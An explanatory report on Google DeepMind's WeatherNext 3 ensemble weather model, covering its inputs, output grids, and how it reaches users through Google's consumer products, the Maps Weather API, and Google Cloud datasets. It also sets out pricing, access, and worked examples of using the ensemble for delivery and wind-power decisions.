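# Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3: where its forecasts are used, who can get them, and how they were received

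## What WeatherNext 3 is and what it forecasts

WeatherNext 3 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that forecasts global weather. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it with Google Research, and the company announced it on 3 September 2026. The model starts a new run every hour, and each run produces 64 possible forecasts. Four main runs a day forecast up to 15 days ahead, while the other twenty, called interim runs, stop at 48 hours. Google uses the forecasts in Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant, sells them to app developers through a weather service, and lets approved users download the underlying data.

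### How weather forecasting works

Most forecasts rely on numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a supercomputer solves the equations of atmospheric physics to predict future weather from current conditions. A ten-day NWP forecast can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines, according to Lam's *GraphCast* (2023), the announcement of an earlier Google model.

Someone in a hill town might want to know on Wednesday whether they can eat lunch outdoors on Saturday. A forecast starts from a complete picture of the atmosphere, but observations from stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. Forecasters fill these by combining the observations with an NWP model. The result, called an analysis, is the best gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. (A reanalysis does the same for past decades, using a single modern model.) The forecast's initialization time is its nominal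 start time, given in UTC, the world's reference clock. If the forecast starts from 06 UTC on Wednesday and lunch is at 12 UTC on Saturday, the lead time is 78 hours.

A finer grid allows more local forecasts. On a grid of 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, each cell is about 28 km across at the equator, so a town in a valley and the ridge above it may have the same forecast temperature. With 0.05-degree cells, about 5 km across, the forecast can give them different temperatures.

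A single run also doesn't show how reliable its forecast is. Small errors in the analysis grow with lead time, so weather centres run many simulations, each starting from a slightly different estimate of the current weather, as Kitsios explained in *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts* (2024), an article for Australia's national science agency. The set of simulations is called an ensemble, and each simulation is a member. If 16 of 64 members predict rain in the town at Saturday lunchtime, the forecast chance of rain is 25%.

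The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves its member states' weather services, supplies data to WeatherNext 3 and is also its main rival. ECMWF runs two ensembles, each with 50 members plus a control forecast that starts from the undisturbed analysis. ENS, the older one, solves physical equations on a grid of about 9 km. AIFS ENS is an AI model with a grid of about 30 km. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that its members start from the same disturbed analyses as those of ENS, and that random noise inside the neural network then makes them diverge further. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems and ended the duplication between HRES, its separate high-resolution forecast, and the ENS control forecast (ECMWF, 2026). Google's documents still use the name HRES for the ECMWF data that WeatherNext 3 uses as input.

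### What goes into a forecast

An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of solving the equations. Its designers train the network on decades of past weather until it can predict the next few hours from the hours before. WeatherNext 3's training data run from 1959 to 30 June 2026. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers the years up to 2015, and data from ECMWF's daily forecasting system cover the rest.

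To make a live forecast, the model needs two ECMWF analyses six hours apart and the 12 most recent hourly satellite mosaics. Google assembles each mosaic from the images of geostationary satellites, which keep a fixed position above the equator and together see most of the globe. The model uses 11 channels of visible and infrared light, which carry information on cloud, water vapour and temperature. Google has released the mosaics as a dataset called SatWeave.

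WeatherNext 3 uses satellite data because analyses arrive late. ECMWF makes a global analysis only every six hours and needs time to produce and publish it. In the model's technical paper, *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that the newest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. A satellite mosaic is about one hour old.

In Google's example, at 14 UTC the newest mosaic shows the sky at 13 UTC, while the newest analysis describes 06 UTC. The model takes in mosaics up to 13 UTC, but it also needs the state of the atmosphere at 08 UTC. No analysis exists for that hour, so Google substitutes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from 06 UTC. The hourly refresh is therefore only partial. Between analyses, the only fresh observations in a run are satellite images, and the winds, pressures and temperatures come from a physics model's short forecast. Google's launch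 post, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), refers to "bypassing traditional modeling constraints". WeatherNext 3 reduces the problem of stale data, but it still needs ECMWF's physics-based system to start a run.

### What comes out

The model predicts the weather in six-hour blocks, each from the two blocks before it. It feeds each prediction back in as input and repeats the step 60 times to reach 15 days. Within each block, it forecasts surface weather hour by hour. The ensemble has 64 forecasts, or members, which all start from the same analysis and images. They differ because of random noise inside the network, the random switching-off of some of its connections, and Google's use of two separately trained copies. One member takes about 6.3 minutes on four of Google's AI chips, which makes 24 runs a day practical.

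Different variables come on different grids. Google sets them out on its model page for developers:

| Grid | What it carries | Time steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05° (about 5 km) | Temperature and dew point at 2 m, from the station head | Hourly | Main and interim |
| 0.1° (about 10 km) | Temperature and dew point at 2 m; wind at 10 m and 100 m; sea-level pressure; sea surface temperature; cloud cover; solar radiation; precipitation | Hourly | Main and interim |
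| 0.25° (about 25 km) | Temperature, humidity, wind, vertical motion and geopotential (a measure of height) at 13 pressure levels | Mostly 6-hourly | Main only |

Two of Google's short descriptions of the model are less precise than this. Its developer portal, Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*, advertises 15-day forecasts "initialized hourly", but only the main runs extend to 15 days. The model page gives the time step as one hour, but according to Rasp and colleagues, the only upper-air variables the model predicts hourly are temperature and geopotential at two pressure levels, and wind at the lowest level.

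The launch post also describes WeatherNext 3's forecasts as "roughly five times sharper" than those of WeatherNext 2, which used a 25 km grid for all variables. That is correct for temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense). For the other surface variables, the grid is two and a half times finer than before, and for the upper air it is unchanged.

The 5 km temperatures come from the station head, a part of the network that Google trained on thermometer readings instead of analyses. To predict what a weather station at any place on Earth would measure, it interpolates the model's internal representation of the weather from the 0.1° grid to that place, and adds the elevation and whether the place is land or sea. The extra detail therefore comes from maps of the terrain and from what the network has learned about stations in similar settings;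 the model does not simulate the air at 5 km. This detail may be what matters for the hill town, since elevation largely explains why the ridge is colder than the valley.

The readings came from about 5,000 airport stations, from ships and buoys, and from roughly 15,000 stations in denser regional networks, most of them in Europe and North America. Rasp and colleagues at first found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They reduced these by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random locations for every hour of training data, with values taken from ECMWF's data. The station head's training in those places therefore relied partly on the kind of data whose errors it was meant to avoid. The launch post presents the 5 km grid as particularly valuable for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, where the training data includes far fewer dense station networks.

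Each run produces three forecasts of rain and snow, and people who download the data have to choose among them. The first follows ECMWF's precipitation data. Google trained the second on IMERG, NASA's satellite-based estimate of global precipitation, and the third on PARDIG, Google's own estimate, which another AI model derives from satellite radar. PARDIG agreed better with ground radar and rain gauges than IMERG did in Google's internal comparison, but Google kept the IMERG version because so many people already use that dataset. It labels the PARDIG version experimental.

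The variables that are new since WeatherNext 2 are mostly of use to the energy industry:

- cloud cover, in total and separately for high, medium and low cloud
- solar radiation at the ground, both the total and the part that arrives as a direct beam from the sun
- the IMERG and PARDIG versions of precipitation
- the station-head temperature and dew point.

Google also trained the model to predict direct sunlight under a clear sky, but the results were much worse than expected and Google does not release them. The launch material lists wind at 100 m, roughly the height of a turbine, among the new variables, although WeatherNext 2 already predicted it. It is unclear whether dew point is new. Rasp and colleagues write that WeatherNext 2 lacked it, but Google's guide for users moving from that model lists an old name for the variable.

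The model also predicts tropical cyclones directly, giving their position, central pressure, strongest winds and size every six hours.

### The earlier models and how they reached users

The first model in the series was GraphCast, which Google DeepMind announced on 14 November 2023 and later renamed WeatherNext Graph. It made a single forecast rather than an ensemble, up to ten days ahead on a 0.25° grid. Google published the code, and ECMWF ran the model live and showed the forecasts on its website, so forecasters had access to GraphCast well before Google's customers did.

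An ensemble model followed on 4 December 2024, when Price and Willson (2024) introduced GenCast in *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions*. GenCast, later called WeatherNext Gen, produced 50-member forecasts up to 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps. It was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it into a forecast over many passes, much as AI image generators do. WeatherNext 2 and 3 need only one pass for each step.

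Google Cloud (2025), the company's cloud computing division, first offered business customers forecasts under the WeatherNext name on 5 March 2025. The forecasts came from Gen and Graph and were available as experimental datasets in BigQuery, a service for storing and querying data, and Earth Engine, a platform for analysing maps and satellite images. Customers had to request access. Carrier, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, was one of the first customers and planned to use the forecasts in a system that manages a home's battery and air conditioning.

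Google released WeatherNext 2 in stages. Its *Release notes* for developers date the first datasets to June 2025 and the first public documentation to 3 October. The general announcement, *WeatherNext 2* (2025), followed on 17 November. By then Google had upgraded the forecasts in Search, Gemini, the weather app on its Pixel phones and its weather service for app developers, and Maps was to follow within weeks. The model's ensemble had 64 members on a 0.25° grid. Its standard data came in six-hour steps, though Google had trained a second network to fill in the hours between them.

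The two older models left service in 2026. GraphCast depended on ECMWF's analysis, so changes to ECMWF's system could make its forecasts worse. Before the May upgrade, ECMWF ran several AI models on two months of analyses from its new system. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reported that ECMWF's own physics-based forecasts improved while GraphCast's got worse. Forecasts worsened most for models that had been fine-tuned on ECMWF's recent operational data, because those models had adapted to the characteristics of the old system. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and the other outside models when the upgrade went live, and warned that anyone else running fine-tuned models on its analysis should expect similar effects.

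WeatherNext 3 runs on that analysis too. Google prepared for the change by training the live version on data up to the end of June 2026, including test data from the new system from January onward. ECMWF's next major upgrade could cause the same problem, and Google would probably have to retrain the model.

Google withdrew the Graph and Gen datasets on 29 July 2026. Its *Model deprecation* notice directed users to WeatherNext 2, which remained the newest model for about another month.

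### The launch and the routes to users

The release notes date WeatherNext 3 to 31 August 2026, when its data was already in Google's cloud. Google announced the model publicly and released the technical paper on 3 September, and began putting the forecasts into its consumer products the same day.

Most people will see the model's forecasts in Search, the Gemini app or Google Maps without knowing their source. App developers can buy forecasts through Google Maps Platform's Weather API, which returns the weather for a given place. Researchers and businesses with Google's approval can query summary figures in BigQuery and Earth Engine, or download all 64 members from Google Cloud Storage. According to Google's schedule, the data appear there at least seven hours after a run's initialization time. Anyone can view live maps and cyclone tracks on Weather Lab, Google's public website for its experimental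 forecasts. Customers who want to run a model themselves on Google's cloud, with their own starting data or forecast length, still get Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2.

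## Search, Gemini, Maps and the Google Maps weather API

In its launch post of 3 September, Google wrote that WeatherNext 3 "will begin powering" the weather in Search, the Gemini app, Google Maps and the Maps Platform Weather API "starting today". It described the model as available globally, but listed no countries and did not say when the rollout would finish.

A weather search on Google brings up a box with current conditions and a forecast for the coming hours and days. On phones, it can also include a line such as "Light to moderate rain from 9:30 AM" (9to5Google, 2023). The Gemini app answers weather questions in conversation, and Maps shows the weather for the area on the map. The Weather API sends numbers to other companies' software and has no display of its own.

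### What Google has confirmed since the launch

The evidence that Google uses WeatherNext 3 is clearer for the Google Maps weather API than for its consumer products. By 5 December 2026, Google had listed WeatherNext 3 among the API's models on the product page, *Deliver AI-powered weather forecasts*. In mid-November, Google DeepMind still wrote on its model page that WeatherNext 3 "is being integrated" into Search, Maps and Gemini, so either the rollout was unfinished or nobody had updated the page. Launch-day reports, such as 9to5Google's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 AI model in Search, Gemini*, repeated Google's announcement without independently checking the products.

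Google's *Weather API release notes*, which run to 10 November 2026, have no entry for WeatherNext 3. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because Google didn't log the API's upgrade to WeatherNext 2 there either.

| Product | Did Google name it for WeatherNext 2? | Did Google name it for WeatherNext 3? | Latest word from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | "Being integrated" (November 2026) |
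| Gemini app | Yes | Yes | "Being integrated" (November 2026) |
| Google Maps | Yes, to follow within weeks | Yes | "Being integrated" (November 2026) |
| Weather API | Yes | Yes | In use (December 2026) |
| Pixel Weather | Yes | No | None on WeatherNext 3 |

Pixel Weather, the ten-day forecast app on Google's Pixel phones, probably uses WeatherNext 3 too, but Google hasn't said so. It mentioned the app when it launched WeatherNext 2, but not in the September announcement or on the November model page. PhoneArena's *You can now expect more accurate weather forecasts from Google* reported that the app gets its data from the Weather API, and so from the new model. Google hasn't confirmed that the app uses the API.

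A better reason to expect the upgrade is that Google put WeatherNext into the core forecasting system behind all its weather features in 2025, according to 9to5Google's *WeatherNext 2 is Google’s most accurate forecasting model*. If WeatherNext 3 has replaced its predecessor in that system, Pixel Weather would get it without a separate announcement. Users can't confirm this from the app. An August 2026 update added the time of the latest forecast, according to Android Authority's *Pixel Weather gets a fresh look and a handy new forecast detail* (2026), but that doesn't show which model produced the forecast.

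### Why the forecast is a blend

Google says on the API's product page that it combines AI models, including WeatherNext, with traditional systems such as numerical weather prediction (NWP) to produce its forecasts. It also says the API uses the "Google Weather forecast", so the consumer products very likely show a similar blend.

When GraphCast and GenCast were its current models, Google wrote in an FAQ for developers that it fed forecasts and observations from weather agencies around the world into an internal forecasting system and used readings from public weather sensors to improve the result. Google doesn't give the weight of each input in the FAQ or on the product page.

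Another of the AI models is MetNet, which Google built for nowcasting, or forecasting the next few hours. When the Weather API became generally available in June 2025, Google's *Hyperlocal weather just got smarter* credited MetNet with the API's current conditions and its rain forecasts for the next 12 hours. MetNet takes in radar, satellite images, station readings and numerical weather prediction data, and produces a new forecast every few minutes.

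WeatherNext 3 can't replace MetNet for forecasts of the next few hours. Its runs take about seven hours to become available, so a run that starts from 09 UTC is ready at about 16 UTC, when its first seven hours have already passed. A shower that formed at 15 UTC can appear on radar and in MetNet's next forecast, but that WeatherNext 3 run has no observation of it. A sensible blend would therefore rely mostly on MetNet for rain in the next few hours, and on WeatherNext and the physics-based models for rain days ahead. Google hasn't published the lead time at which one takes over from the other. Its promise of rain forecasts "up to 50% more accurate" applies to plans a day or more ahead, which fits this division.

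MetNet's inputs and coverage also vary by region:

- **United States and Europe:** in 2023, Google Research's *MetNet-3* announced 12-hour rain forecasts in Google products for the contiguous United States and parts of Europe.
- **Japan:** Google developed its nowcast with the forecasting company Weathernews, which supplied rainfall analyses drawing on about 13,000 observation sites and reports from app users. Search began showing rain in five-minute steps there in July 2024.
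- **Africa:** nowcasts reached Search on 28 March 2025. They rely on satellite data and ground observations, and Google can update them every 15 minutes at a resolution of about 5 km, according to Brempong (2025), in *New AI-powered weather forecasts are coming to people across Africa*.

Search doesn't show which model a forecast comes from. A 40% chance of rain at 6 pm, for example, might come mainly from MetNet, WeatherNext 3 or a physics-based model. The update time doesn't identify the source either, because Google refreshes the API's hourly forecast every 30 minutes, while WeatherNext 3 starts only one run an hour. Some of those refreshes must come from other inputs.

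Under "current conditions", Google takes both the chance of rain and the amount over the past hour from its most recent forecast, not from a gauge. Because Google's apps use a blended forecast, comparing them with the weather outside would test the whole blend rather than WeatherNext 3 alone. For the same reason, WeatherNext 3's own test results don't directly show how accurate Search is.

Google takes severe weather warnings from official agencies such as the US National Weather Service and the UK's Met Office, but not every device shows them. A journalist who asked a Google Home speaker about the weather in Chicago during a severe cold spell got a temperature of −3°F (about −19°C) but no alert, although the National Weather Service and two local stations had alerts on their sites. The account appears in Creative Collaboration's *Here’s how Google Home gets the data for its weather forecast*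 (2026), a copy of an Android Police article.

### The Weather API

The Weather API is the paid version of Google's forecast. A developer's software sends a latitude and longitude, and Google returns the weather for that point. Google opened a preview in April 2025, made the API generally available two months later, and added official weather alerts that November.

| Service | Reach | How often Google refreshes it |
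|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | Now | Every 15 minutes |
| Hourly forecast | 240 hours | Every 30 minutes |
| Daily forecast | 10 days | Every 30 minutes |

WeatherNext 3's main runs reach 15 days, but API customers get only the first 10. Google also offers two experimental services for short-term precipitation forecasts. One forecasts six hours of rain and snow in short segments, which last two minutes in the sample response on Google's page *Get minute forecast (Experimental)*. The other provides rain maps only for the United States and Europe.

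According to the FAQ, the API covers every country except Japan, Korea and territories where Google prohibits its use. At first it also left out remote places such as deserts, mountain tops and the open ocean. Google planned to improve the service through 2025 and may have filled some of these gaps since. A request for an unsupported place returns an error.

Under its early December 2026 price list, Google gives each customer 10,000 free weather API requests a month, then charges $0.15 per thousand up to 100,000. The rate falls in steps to $0.038 per thousand above five million. Air quality data start at $5 per thousand requests and pollen data at $10. India has a separate price list.

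Customers can make up to 6,000 requests a minute but can't download the forecasts in bulk. For the experimental services, Google also requires attribution, limits storage of the data to one hour and forbids using it in an app whose main purpose is to provide weather information. A delivery app can therefore show rain at the delivery address, but a developer can't use the minute forecast to build a competitor to Pixel Weather.

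### One address, two ways to get the chance of rain

Google says food delivery and logistics companies already use the Google Maps weather API to estimate arrival times and adjust prices. For example, a delivery company might want to know the chance of rain at a customer's address at 3 pm the next day to decide whether to send a bicycle or a van.

A firm that delivers by bicycle can send the API a location's coordinates and get the chance and amount of precipitation for a given hour. Google says the amount is the precipitation to expect if any falls. A forecast of 20% and 5 mm therefore means that the hour will probably be dry, but that any rain would soak the cyclist. A firm that makes 2,000 deliveries a day and sends one request for each would send 60,000 requests in a 30-day month. The first 10,000 are free and the rest cost $7.50 in total.

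For a forecast at one address tomorrow, the API is a better choice than raw WeatherNext 3 data, which would take more work. The firm would first need Google's approval. It would then have to find the grid cell that contains the address, pick one of the model's three precipitation forecasts, decide how much rain counts as rain (0.2 mm, say) and calculate the share of ensemble members that exceed that amount between 3 pm and 4 pm. The result would apply to a cell about 10 km across and would lack the other models and sensor readings that Google blends into the API's forecasts.

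The raw data become useful when the firm has a question about several places at once. If the API gives a 30% chance of rain at each of two depots, and the manager needs spare vans when it rains at either, the two percentages don't show how likely that is. The chance could be anywhere from 30%, if rain at one depot always means rain at the other, to 60%, if it never rains at both. With all 64 members, the firm can estimate the chance by counting how many have rain at either depot. The raw data also cover days 11 to 15, which the API doesn't.

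### Do poorly served regions gain most?

Google expects rain forecasts to improve most in regions where they have been less reliable. It also says that countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific have often gone without detailed regional forecasts because these need expensive supercomputers, whereas WeatherNext 3 provides the same grid everywhere. A town in Bolivia gets temperature forecasts at the same grid spacing as a town in Germany, but the forecasts may not be equally accurate.

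The best supporting evidence is a test by Rasp and colleagues, which compared forecasts for 2024 with readings from airport weather stations that the model had not seen in training. At short lead times, the station head's temperature error was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than that of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Airport stations exist worldwide, so this is some evidence that the model works beyond Europe and North America. But the researchers withheld only a random 5% of the stations, or about 250 worldwide, and few of these are in countries with few airport stations. The reported error reductions also combine all the withheld stations, so they don't show whether forecasts improved more in Kenya than in Germany.

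The rain results are harder to use. Errors fell by up to 60% against IMERG, but Google had trained the model on IMERG, which was the only one of the test's three rain datasets with global coverage. The reductions were smaller against independent measurements, at up to 30% for a radar-based dataset that covers only the contiguous United States and up to 10% for rain gauges, which are also unevenly spread. None of these figures is specific to the regions in Google's claim.

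There are also reasons for doubt. The artificial stations that reduced the model's biases in the Andes and Himalayas added no new measurements from the mountains. Google's published accuracy figures for the Weather API don't resolve the doubt, because they include separate results only for North America and Europe and end in July 2025, before WeatherNext 2 reached the API.

On balance, the claim is plausible, particularly for rain a day or more ahead, where countries without a good regional model have the most room for improvement. Testing it would require scoring the forecasts in each region against gauges and stations that Google kept out of training. In Africa, a test of the consumer forecast would also have to separate WeatherNext 3's contribution from that of MetNet, which had supplied short-term rain forecasts in Search for more than a year before the launch.

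## Forecast data on Google Cloud for researchers, developers and businesses

The forecasts on Google Cloud come directly from WeatherNext 3, without the other models and sensor readings that Google blends into its weather API. Of the three services that offer them, only Cloud Storage has all 64 ensemble members. BigQuery and Earth Engine have summary figures for surface weather.

### How to get access

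Applicants enter the email address of a Google account in an online request form, and Google typically approves requests within five to seven business days. One approval covers all three services. Applicants don't need a paid contract, and students and people who have never used Google Cloud can apply. Anyone without a Google Cloud account can open one for free.

In September, Google asked applicants for a personal or company account. This was awkward for companies whose software fetches a new forecast every hour, because the software would depend on one employee's login. By November, Google also accepted service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person.

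The same approval opens the archive of past forecasts, which Google keeps in the same datasets as the live ones.

### What each service holds

| | Cloud Storage: full ensemble | Cloud Storage: statistics | BigQuery | Earth Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface weather | All 64 members | Mean and five percentiles | Mean and five percentiles | Mean and five percentiles |
| Upper air | 13 pressure levels, main runs only | None | None | None |
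| Tools | Python | Python | SQL | Python or JavaScript |
| Typical use | Training other models, custom risk estimates | Hourly series for many places | Matching forecasts with business records | Maps, overlays on satellite images |

The percentiles are the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. If the 10th percentile of tomorrow's noon temperature is 14°C, about six of the 64 members predict a lower temperature.

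BigQuery suits a company that already keeps its records in tables. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on BigQuery* includes a sample query that matches the forecast grid to a list of shops and returns the temperature, wind and rain at each one. In Earth Engine, each forecast hour is a global image with a layer for each statistic, so a user can lay the forecast over a map of crops or forests. Both services receive each forecast run 15 to 25 minutes after Cloud Storage does.

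The Cloud Storage files use the Zarr format, which splits a large grid into compressed chunks. A program can read the chunks that cover Kenya, for example, without downloading the rest of the world. Google stores the full ensemble with two time axes, one for the six-hour blocks and one for the hours within each block, and users have to join them to get an hourly series. The statistics files have a single hourly axis.

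A single run contains a lot of data. The 0.1° grid has 1,801 rows and 3,600 columns, or about 6.5 million points. For each point and hour, Google provides six statistics for each of 19 surface variables, which makes 114 figures. Over the 360 hours of a main run, that comes to:

6.5 million points × 360 hours × 114 statistics ≈ 270 billion values

The 5 km temperatures and dew points add about 110 billion more. The full ensemble has 64 members instead of six statistics, so its surface data are more than ten times as large.

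A complete global 64-member forecast is probably larger than the "hundreds of gigabytes" that Google tells users it contains. At four bytes per value, a single surface variable on the 0.1° grid takes about 600 GB before compression, and a run has more than a dozen such variables.

### What users pay for

Google's guides to the three services mention no fee for the forecasts themselves. Users pay Google Cloud's usual charges for moving and querying data, but the guides give no price per gigabyte or per query. To estimate a bill, new users have to work out how much data a job will use and look up the rate in Google Cloud's general price lists.

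- **Storage:** Google keeps the files at its own expense, so users pay for storage only if they make copies.
- **Downloads:** the full ensemble sits in us-east1, one of Google's data centre regions in the eastern United States. A program that runs in the same region pays no transfer fee. Anyone who reads the files from another region, or from a university's own computers, pays for the network traffic. Google doesn't bill readers of the statistics files for it.
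- **Queries:** the cost of a BigQuery query depends largely on how much of the table it has to read, so Google advises users to specify a run and to select only the columns they need.

Following that advice can reduce the amount of data a query reads by more than a hundredfold. If each number takes eight bytes, one statistic for one main run is about 19 GB, while all 114 statistics come to about 2.1 TB. Google's first sample query doesn't follow the advice, because it selects every column and doesn't specify a run. It is limited to one row, which may limit the cost, but a cautious user would add a date before trying it.

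Older forecasts may cost more to read. After 28 days, Google moves the full ensemble files to Nearline, a cheaper type of storage for rarely read data. Google normally charges for each gigabyte read from Nearline.

### What the summary figures leave out

Suppose an electricity company owns two wind farms whose turbines stop when the wind at 100 m drops below 3 m/s. The forecast for 6 pm tomorrow puts the 10th percentile of wind speed at 3 m/s at both sites, so each farm has about a 10% chance of stopping. The company can cover the loss of one farm but would have to buy expensive power if both stopped together.

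As with rain at the delivery firm's two depots, the separate percentages don't determine the chance that both farms are calm at once. It could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and it would be 1% if calm at one farm were independent of calm at the other.

With the full ensemble, the company can count the members in which both farms have too little wind. For example, if six of the 64 members have too little wind at the first farm, six have too little at the second, and five members are in both groups, the chance that both farms stop is 5 in 64, or about 8%. That overlap would make sense if a single area of high pressure was likely to settle over both sites.

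The same problem arises with totals over time. The correct way to get a cautious estimate of the energy a wind farm will produce overnight is to add up the hours within each member and then take the 10th percentile of the 64 totals. Adding up the 10th percentiles for each hour would usually give too low an estimate, because a member with little wind at 8 pm may have plenty at 4 am.

Even for one place and one hour, five percentiles give only rough probabilities. If the 10th percentile is 2.5 m/s and the 25th is 4 m/s, the chance of a wind below 3 m/s is somewhere between 10% and 25%. The percentiles also stop at the 90th, so they don't show how strong the wind would be in the windiest tenth of the ensemble members.

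The individual ensemble members also have limits, because Google trained the model mainly to be accurate at each place and hour separately, and much less to capture how places vary together. Rasp and colleagues tested its rain forecasts over areas of different sizes and found no systematic loss of skill over larger ones, which suggests that the patterns within each member are mostly realistic.

The 5 km temperatures are less reliable for this kind of question. According to Google's *Benefits and limitations*, a member's station-head temperatures can be too warm or too cold across the whole world at once. Counting members would therefore tend to overstate the chance that two distant cities are both unusually hot. The 0.1° temperatures are probably better for estimating that chance.

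Users of BigQuery and Earth Engine got more detail from the previous model, WeatherNext 2, because Google released all 64 of its members on both services. Google hasn't explained the change, but the amount of data is a likely reason. WeatherNext 3's finer grid and hourly steps give each surface variable in a main run about 37 times as many values as in WeatherNext 2.

### Finding a city's temperature range in Earth Engine

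For many questions, the summary figures are enough. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine* includes a short Python program that plots a day of temperatures for New York. It works like this:

1. Open the 0.1° collection and choose a run by its initialization time, such as 00 UTC on 1 May 2026.
2. Keep only the first 24 forecast hours.
3. Draw a rectangle around the city, from 40.5° to 40.9° north and from 73.70° to 74.26° west.
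4. Select three layers: the mean, the 10th percentile and the 90th percentile of temperature at 2 m.
5. Read the three values in every grid cell for every hour, then average them across the cells.
6. Subtract 273.15 to convert from kelvin to Celsius. Plot the mean as a line, with a shaded band from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Earth Engine does the filtering on Google's computers, so the user receives around 2,000 values instead of 270 billion.

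At each hour, about 80% of the members should fall inside the band. The band is only approximate for the city as a whole, because averaging the cells' 10th percentiles doesn't give exactly the 10th percentile of the city's average temperature. The band also doesn't give a range for the day's highest temperature, since some members may peak at 2 pm and others at 4 pm.

A forecast that starts at 00 UTC on 1 May starts at 8 pm on 30 April in New York, so someone who wants all of 1 May in New York needs to start four hours into the forecast. The 5 km collection would show more local variation for a city with hills or a coastline.

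### Forecasts for wind and solar power

In its launch post, Google said grid operators and renewable energy developers could use its wind, cloud and sunlight forecasts to predict how much power they will generate and match it with demand.

For wind power, the main variable is the wind at 100 m, which Google provides as a speed and as separate eastward and northward components. The speed is safer to use when working with averages. If half the ensemble members have an 8 m/s wind from the west and half have an 8 m/s wind from the east, every member has a good wind for generating power and the mean speed is 8 m/s, but both components average to zero.

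But even the mean speed gives a poor estimate of average power. Until a turbine reaches its maximum output, the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If half the members have a wind of 4 m/s and half have 10 m/s, the mean is 7 m/s. The cube of 7 is 343, but the average of 4 cubed and 10 cubed is 532, so an estimate based on the mean speed would be more than a third too low. For one turbine, the percentiles avoid this problem because the 10th percentile of wind speed gives the 10th percentile of power, as long as the wind isn't strong enough to make the turbine shut down.

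Subtracting the direct beam from the total sunlight gives the light scattered by clouds and air. Ordinary solar panels can use both kinds, while power plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors need the direct beam. Google gives the energy per square metre over each hour in joules, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to average watts. A forecast of 1.8 million joules means an average of 500 watts per square metre.

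Google withheld its inaccurate forecasts of clear-sky sunlight, the amount a cloudless sky would give, although its September catalogue entry for the 5 km data still listed them among the highlights. Solar forecasters often compare this amount with the expected sunlight to separate the effect of cloud from that of the sun's height. Users who need it have to calculate it some other way.

Rasp and colleagues tested the energy forecasts on 2024 weather and found substantially lower errors than those of ENS for sunlight and every type of cloud cover. However, they measured the errors against ECMWF's own modelled values, which WeatherNext 3 had learned to predict. They didn't test the forecasts against measurements of sunlight at solar farms or wind at turbine height. Their closest test was of wind at a height of 10 m at airport weather stations, where the new model reduced the error by about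 5% at short lead times. An energy company would do well to compare past forecasts with its own farms' output before relying on them.

### The archive of past forecasts

Google's archive has 24 runs a day from 1 January 2026. For 2024 and 2025, it has eight a day: the four main runs, plus 48-hour runs that start at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC.

Google seems to have changed its plan for those two years. In September, it was still adding the data and described the shorter runs as hourly. By November, its guide listed only the eight runs a day and no longer described the archive as unfinished.

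The archive is a fair test of the model only if the version that made the forecasts wasn't trained on the weather it was forecasting. The live version was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, so a wind farm operator couldn't use that version's forecasts for 2025 to judge fairly how often it would have missed a calm spell that year.

Rasp and colleagues describe other versions of the model that could avoid this problem, because their training data stop before the start of 2024, 2025 or 2026. But Google's data guides don't specify which version produced the archived forecasts. Unless Google confirms that it used those versions, forecasts from July 2026 onward are the safest to test.

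### Moving from the older datasets

People who used Google's first two WeatherNext models, Gen and Graph, had to change datasets in 2026. In May, Google planned to retire both models on 15 July, but it later postponed this to 29 July. Google warned those who switched to WeatherNext 2 that ECMWF's May upgrade might have made that model less accurate. It was considering an update, WN 2.1, but gave no date.

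Google now recommends WeatherNext 3 over WeatherNext 2, which remains available. Anyone who moved to WeatherNext 2 in July has a good reason to move again.

Existing users don't need a new approval, but they need to change their code. Google renamed many variables. For example, "2m_temperature" became "temperature_2m". BigQuery queries that count ensemble members won't work on the new tables, so users who run them will have to switch to Cloud Storage or stay with WeatherNext 2.

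The change is different for Graph users, because Graph made a single forecast. Google offers them the ensemble mean, which also gives one value for each place and time, but that value is an average of the members' forecasts. If half the members predict a storm over one town and half predict it over another 200 km away, the mean shows a weaker storm spread across both, which no member predicts. The mean is reasonable for temperature a week ahead, but it can understate a storm's severity.

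WeatherNext 2 also has a longer record, with ensemble means that go back to 2022. The archive described in the WeatherNext 3 guides starts in 2024.

### Help from Google

Google provides most support by email and doesn't promise to reply within a set time. It asks people who report a problem to include the run's initialization time, the variable, the location and a short piece of code that reproduces the error. Delivery times normally vary by about 15 minutes, and Google asks users to report delays of more than an hour.

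Google's support page offers paid Google Cloud support only to customers who run a WeatherNext model themselves on its cloud, so a support contract is of little use to those who only use the forecast data. For models whose code Google has published, users can report problems on GitHub, a software-sharing site. A company that needs the forecasts for daily decisions should therefore have another source ready in case a forecast is late or missing.

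### Who uses the data

Few outside users of the WeatherNext 3 data are publicly known. The clearest example is Open-Meteo, which collects forecasts from many weather models and passes them on to app developers. By December 2026, it was offering the WeatherNext 3 mean and percentiles.

For most ensembles, Open-Meteo measures uncertainty with the standard deviation of the individual forecasts, called members. It works without the members for WeatherNext 3, so its *Ensemble Mean API* estimates the standard deviation by subtracting the 10th percentile from the 90th and dividing by 2.5631. This is exact if the members follow a bell curve, which is often roughly true of temperature.

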